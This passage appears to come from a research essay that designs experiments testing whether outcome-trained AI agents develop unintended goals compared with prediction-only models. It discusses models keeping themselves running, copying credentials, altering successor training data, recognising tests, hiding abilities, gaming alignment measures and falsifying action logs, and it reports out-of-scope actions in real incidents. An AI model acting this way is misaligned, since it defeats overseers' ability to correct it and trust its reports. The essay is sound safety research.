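| Does outcome-based training produce unintended goals that prediction training does not? | Yes. Models rewarded for results pursue such goals, and models trained only to predict almost never do. | No. Both kinds pursue them about equally often, or hardly at all. |
| Does the difference grow with capability? | Yes. More capable agents find more ways to pursue a wrong goal. | No. More capable agents understand better what people meant. |
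| How much performance does a system lose, at equal computing cost, if it may only answer? | Little, except on long computer tasks. | So much that few people would accept the loss. |
| Do people check advice well enough for their approval to matter? | Yes. They stop most dangerous plans if they have time to read them. | No. They approve nearly everything. |
| Do buyers and regulators choose advisers when they could have either? | Often, where mistakes are expensive. | Rarely, unless a law requires it. |

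The answers could easily be mixed. Researchers might find that outcome-based training produces dangerous goals and that customers buy agents anyway. That would support Bengio's account of the danger, but not his hope that a safe alternative will make agreement easier.

### One model, trained three ways

The most useful single experiment would start with one base model, fresh from pre-training. Researchers would train copies of it on the same office and programming tasks in three ways:

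- **Prediction only:** the model reads a fixed set of records of earlier attempts, and training scores how well it predicts what each action led to.
- **Short-horizon rewards:** the model attempts the tasks, and training rewards each step for its immediate result.
- **Long-horizon rewards:** the model works through projects of several hundred steps, and training rewards only the final result.

Each group needs perhaps ten models, each trained on the material in a different random order, because a single model might pick up an odd goal by chance. The records for the prediction group should come from people or from the base model, because a group trained on the long-horizon models' records might learn those models' goals by imitation.

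The models also have to be equally capable when researchers test them. Otherwise, the long-horizon models might break into a server more often simply because the other models lack the skill. Researchers could save each model many times during training and compare versions that score about the same on unfamiliar problems, including direct questions about how to get around a monitor.

This matching is becoming more difficult. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that new models' capabilities are getting harder to measure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also lists as a limitation that models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. If a model hid its ability, researchers would match it with weaker models.

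All the models would then do new jobs in the same scaffold, with the same tools. A model trained only to predict doesn't choose actions, so the scaffold would use it to estimate how likely each available action was to complete the job, then carry out the action with the highest estimate. Researchers would repeat the tests without tools, so that each model could only advise a person. Comparing the results would separate the effect of training from the effect of being able to act.

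Every job would give the model a chance to do something forbidden that doesn't help complete the job, such as keeping itself running after the job ends, copying login details it doesn't need, or altering the data that will train its successor. The action shouldn't help because an agent that disables its off-switch to finish a job may only be too persistent. Ideally, the action would also lower the model's score, since an agent that gives up 5% of its score to collect passwords is probably pursuing something other than the job.

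The main measure would be the share of runs in which a model takes the opportunity or advises a person to take it. Researchers would also record how much of its score the model gives up and whether it hides what it did. They would also check whether it pursues the same aim in unrelated jobs, such as accounting and programming, because a lasting goal should appear in both.

Three controls would rule out simpler explanations:

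- Some jobs offer a decoy, an equally strange forbidden action that gains the model nothing, such as renaming a stranger's file. A model that is only trying things at random should take the decoy about as often as the real opportunity.
- Some jobs reverse the consequence, as Lynch and colleagues did in their labelling test. If the same action would now shorten the model's running time, a model that wants to keep running should avoid it.
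- The people who grade the records don't know how each model was trained.

### What each result would mean

Suppose every group takes the decoy in about 1% of runs. The rates for the real opportunities could then come out in several ways:

- **20% for long-horizon models, 5% for short-horizon models and 1% for prediction-only models.** This should move the doubters a long way, especially if the gap is wider for larger base models.
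- **20% for long-horizon models and 1% for the others.** Long-range rewards would then be the problem. This would support limits on planning horizons, such as MONA's, more than a ban on all agents.
- **1% for all three.** Bengio's side should move. Training only to predict would have produced a safe model, but so would the ordinary ways of training an agent.
- **20% for all three.** The models probably learned their goals in pre-training, by imitating people. Avoiding rewards would then not be enough. LawZero could still be right that sorting facts from claims prevents imitation, and a fourth group trained on sorted records would test that.

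Restricting long-horizon models to advice gives little protection if, in the runs without tools, they steer people towards forbidden actions about as often as they take those actions themselves when they have tools.

Before matching the models on capability, researchers could use them to estimate how much performance developers give up by training models only to predict. For example, the prediction-only models might need three times as much computing power to reach the same score. Taking away a model's tools causes a separate loss, which researchers could measure by randomly assigning skilled people to do the same long task with the same model acting as either an adviser or an agent.

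### How far a result should move someone

How much people should change their minds depends on how strongly each view predicted the result. Bayes' rule gives the amount:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the result on one view ÷ its probability on the other)

Suppose long-horizon models show more unintended goals than prediction-only models. A neutral reader might have given this result a probability of 0.6 if the choice between agents and advisers matters a great deal, and 0.2 if it matters little. The result is three times as likely in the first case, so someone who began at 50% on the choice mattering a great deal should move to 75%. Someone who began at 10% should move to 25%, and someone who began at 90% should move to about 96%.

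The opposite result had probabilities of 0.4 and 0.8 under the two views, so it would turn even odds into one to two, or 33%. A second experiment as informative as the first could raise the odds from three to one to nine to one, but only if the two experiments didn't share the same faults. If they used the same base model and test jobs, the second would add much less evidence.

Both sides should write down their probabilities before they see the results, because a doubter who raises the 0.2 to 0.6 afterwards can avoid changing their mind.

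### Studies that come close

Several studies already contain parts of this experiment. In the MONA tests, agents with long horizons cheated far more than agents with short ones. But the cheating raised the agents' scores on the task itself, so it isn't evidence of a goal outside the task.

Qi, Wright and colleagues looked for such goals. After large-scale training on results, their model cheated recklessly but showed no sign of self-preservation. They compared it with the version from before this training, which was probably also less capable, so the result doesn't show whether changes in its behavior came from new goals or new abilities.

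The 2026 study that trained models on records of agents at work shows why comparison groups matter. Even training on harmless records made models do worse on general safety tests. If the study had only compared the models trained on harmful records before and after training, the harmful actions would have seemed to cause the whole decline.

### How LawZero's own claims could fail

The search that Bengio and colleagues propose could refute their claim that dangerous Predictors are rare, but finding none would prove much less. If testers examined 300 Predictors with a test that never misses a dangerous one, and found none, they could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1% are dangerous. To lower that limit to one in a billion, they would need to examine about three billion. Bengio and colleagues therefore say that certifying safety would take either an argument for why a Predictor's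 errors can't combine to make it dangerous, or careful sampling, perhaps with methods that physicists use to estimate how common different states of a system are.

The designers should also set the acceptable level of added risk before testing begins. Otherwise, a developer whose Predictors counted as dangerous could make them pass by raising that level.

The guardrail could fail even if the Predictor is honest, because the risks from many permitted answers can add up. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting a total risk budget for a fixed period of use and dividing it among the answers. If the budget is 1 unit of log-odds and each answer adds at most 0.01, the system can give 100 answers without exceeding the budget, assuming the risks simply sum. Testers could look for a series of questions whose answers all pass the check but together explain how to make a toxin. Finding one would be strong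 evidence that the guardrail wasn't adequate for that use.

Compliance with the ban on training for consequences is hard to confirm from a system's behaviour. Inspectors would have to read the training code and find out why the developer kept one version of the Predictor and dropped another.

### Testing the people who check and buy

Anthropic's coding study, in which hired testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands, is a good model for research on how well people check advice. A stronger version would use professionals working on their own projects, and vary the length of the plans and the time they have to read them. If participants stopped 80% of dangerous plans with ten steps but only 15% of those with two hundred, human approval would offer real protection for short plans, but much less for the kind that a superintelligent adviser might write.

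Current sales are poor evidence of what buyers would choose, because no company sells an adviser proven to have no hidden goals. A fairer test would be to offer hospitals or power companies an adviser and an agent of similar quality at the same price, with insurance premiums that reflect the expected damage from each. Regulators' choices are easier to observe. Researchers could count how many licences require a person to approve every action, and how many of those drop the requirement within a few years, as Utah's prescribing pilot does after 100 patients.

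### When models recognise the test

A model may recognize that someone is testing it, and this evaluation awareness can make almost any of these results misleading. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6. It accepted much of the evidence but questioned whether the alignment tests were sensitive enough, partly because evaluation awareness might have weakened them. Anthropic acknowledged in August that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

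Passing a safety test is weaker evidence that an agent is safe if a dangerous agent can recognise the test. As a rough example, suppose a safe agent passes 95% of the time, and a dangerous one passes half the time when it doesn't recognise the test. If the dangerous agent never recognises the test, a pass turns even odds into 1.9 to one in favour of safety. If it recognises the test 80% of the time and always behaves well when it does, it passes 90% of the time. A pass then changes even odds only to about 1.06 to one, which is very little evidence of safety.

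If models in the three-way experiment can tell they are being tested, that would probably hide a difference between the groups rather than create one. Long-horizon models have the most practice at working out what earns a reward, so they may be the best at spotting a test and behaving well in it. It would therefore be convincing if they still misbehaved more than the other models. Good behavior by all three groups would support the doubters less than it seems to, because the long-horizon models might have behaved well only because they spotted the test.

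Models can also learn to pass particular tests without recognising them as tests. Ajeya Cotra of METR writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game the published measures of alignment. Outside researchers could reduce this problem by keeping their test jobs secret from the developers.

Even the records of a test may be wrong. Wijk and colleagues found that agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified parts of about 7% of the records examined, making it look as though they had run a different command. The falsifications were small, but they are a reason to record a model's actions on a machine it can't reach.

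### Counting incidents without knowing the opportunities

Reports from real use are less artificial than tests, but a count of incidents means little unless it is divided by the number of chances to cause one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four incidents, or one for every 120 million records searched. But only 9.2 million of those records showed possible signs of internet access, and among these the rate was about one incident for every 2.3 million records.

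Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's scope in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. These actions affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. The two figures also count different things, since an action outside the scope of a test need not be a break-in. Even so, someone who saw only one figure would think such behaviour either almost never happens or is routine, depending on which figure it was.

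Comparing agents with advisers would require companies to publish how often each kind of system could have caused harm and how often it did. For an agent, the opportunities for harm are runs in which it had the necessary access and something to gain. For an adviser, they are recommendations that someone followed and that could have done damage if wrong. Companies could then report harm per thousand completed jobs for both.

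### From today's systems to superintelligence

Good measurements of current models may still be a poor guide to much more capable ones. In October 2026, three METR researchers assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied on the report alone.

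Limited capability is a sound reason to think a present model is safe, but that reason disappears as models become more capable. If a model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous aim and a one in 10,000 chance of achieving it if it does, the risk is one in 100,000. If the chance of success rises to 50%, the risk becomes 5%, which is 5,000 times higher, even though the model is no worse aligned than before.

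Evaluators have relied on this kind of reassurance before. METR (2025) thought that Claude Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would miss, but still judged the risk of sabotage low, partly because the model's capabilities were limited. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August.

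Such judgements also go out of date quickly. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the speed, the three months between July and the October review would have brought as much progress as six months did before. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

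Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because it might have helped other developers speed up. Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views instead of trusting the evaluators' judgement.

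Researchers could test extrapolation by running the three-way experiment on base models of several sizes and forecasting each model's result from the results of smaller models. Several correct forecasts in a row would give some reason to trust the next one. They wouldn't rule out a sudden change, which Anthropic lists as a limitation of its own assessment, or an agent that behaves well only until it is strong enough to win a conflict.

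Evidence about what causes unintended goals should carry over to larger models better than evidence about the harm those goals do. If long-horizon rewards produced unintended goals at every size tested, we would have good reason to expect the same from a larger model trained the same way. But if small models with such goals never escaped, that might only mean they were too weak.
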